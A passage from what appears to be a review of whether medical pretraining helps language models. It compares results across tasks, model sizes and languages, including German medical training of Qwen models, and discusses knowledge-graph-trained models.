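The best system was a general model, Mixtral-8x22B, with 85% accuracy when its prompt included five worked examples with explanations. That is less impressive given that 70% of the answers for the depression trials are "no". The comparison is also uneven, because Laï-king and Paroubek report each model's best result over several prompting methods, but models that could only take short prompts had to answer without examples. They also counted an answer as wrong if neither "yes" nor "no" was among the model's 20 most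 likely next tokens, which would penalise a model that had become worse at following instructions.

Laï-king and Paroubek describe earlier work on extracting facts from trial reports, in which models had to find the sentences that bear on each CONSORT item. Neither GPT-4 with examples in its prompt nor a biomedical generative model trained on the task did better than PubMedBERT, a small medical encoder. The comparison dates from 2024, so it doesn't cover the general models of 2026.

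### How task, size and language matter

Medical training has helped most consistently when the training text resembled the text in the task and developers then fine-tuned the model on that task, as with PubMedBERT on abstracts and the clinical T5 models on notes. Medical training has helped least, and often done harm, when a generative model had to follow an instruction about a document without further training. Some recent models are exceptions, such as Baichuan-M3, which beat its base model on Warner and colleagues' open-ended tasks. Most of the exam results that favour medical models aren't evidence about either situation.

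Small models have more to gain on exams but also seem to lose more on other tasks, as the two OpenBioLLM models show. In the November 2026 study, training larger models took far more computing, and for the same amount of computing, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gained about 12 times as much in preference score as the largest. Yet the larger models came closer to the next size up. The 7B model's preference score against the general Qwen2.5 14B rose from 0.26 to 0.46, while the 3B model's score against the 7B rose only from 0.07 to 0.16. The judge's preferences partly reflect style, so these figures probably overstate how much of the gap in medical ability had closed.

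The age of the general model may matter as much as its size. Qwen3 models gained less than Qwen2.5 models of similar size on most measures, and the final Qwen3 8B did slightly worse than the original in the judge's comparisons. Newer general models have probably already learned more German and medicine.

Language is the hardest factor to separate from the rest. After training on German medical pages, Qwen2.5 7B's score on German translations of school maths problems rose from 48.0% to 65.7%, a gain that medical knowledge can't explain. The model probably became better at German or at giving its answer in the expected form, and either would also improve its free-text answers about medicine. This study had no control model trained on ordinary German text, whereas Doll and colleagues included one for their exam questions.

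Medical knowledge learned in English doesn't transfer reliably to German either. BioMistral averaged 43.6% on Doll and colleagues' German tests, or 48.2% after merging, while the general Mistral 7B scored 49.7%. The Mistral model was a later version than the one BioMistral started from, so part of the difference may not be due to language.

### Models trained on knowledge graphs

Graph-trained encoders have been tested on several tasks, and the benefits are narrow. BALI was much better at linking medical names to database entries but only slightly better at relation extraction. BERT gained less than one point from UMLS text on each BLURB task other than question answering.

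The gap is much wider for generative models. Dedhia and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Kansal and Jha all tested their graph-trained models on question answering, but none reported results for summarising notes, rewriting abstracts, extracting facts from records or appraising trials. Models such as Lung-R1 and RES-MR use graphs for diagnosis and choosing medicines, but their developers trained them for those tasks, so their results don't show whether skill gained on graph-based questions carries over to other tasks.

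This would be easy to test, because researchers could run both Dedhia and colleagues' model and the QwQ-32B it started from on LongHealth's questions. Questions about missing information would be the most revealing, because training questions built from graph paths always have an answer.
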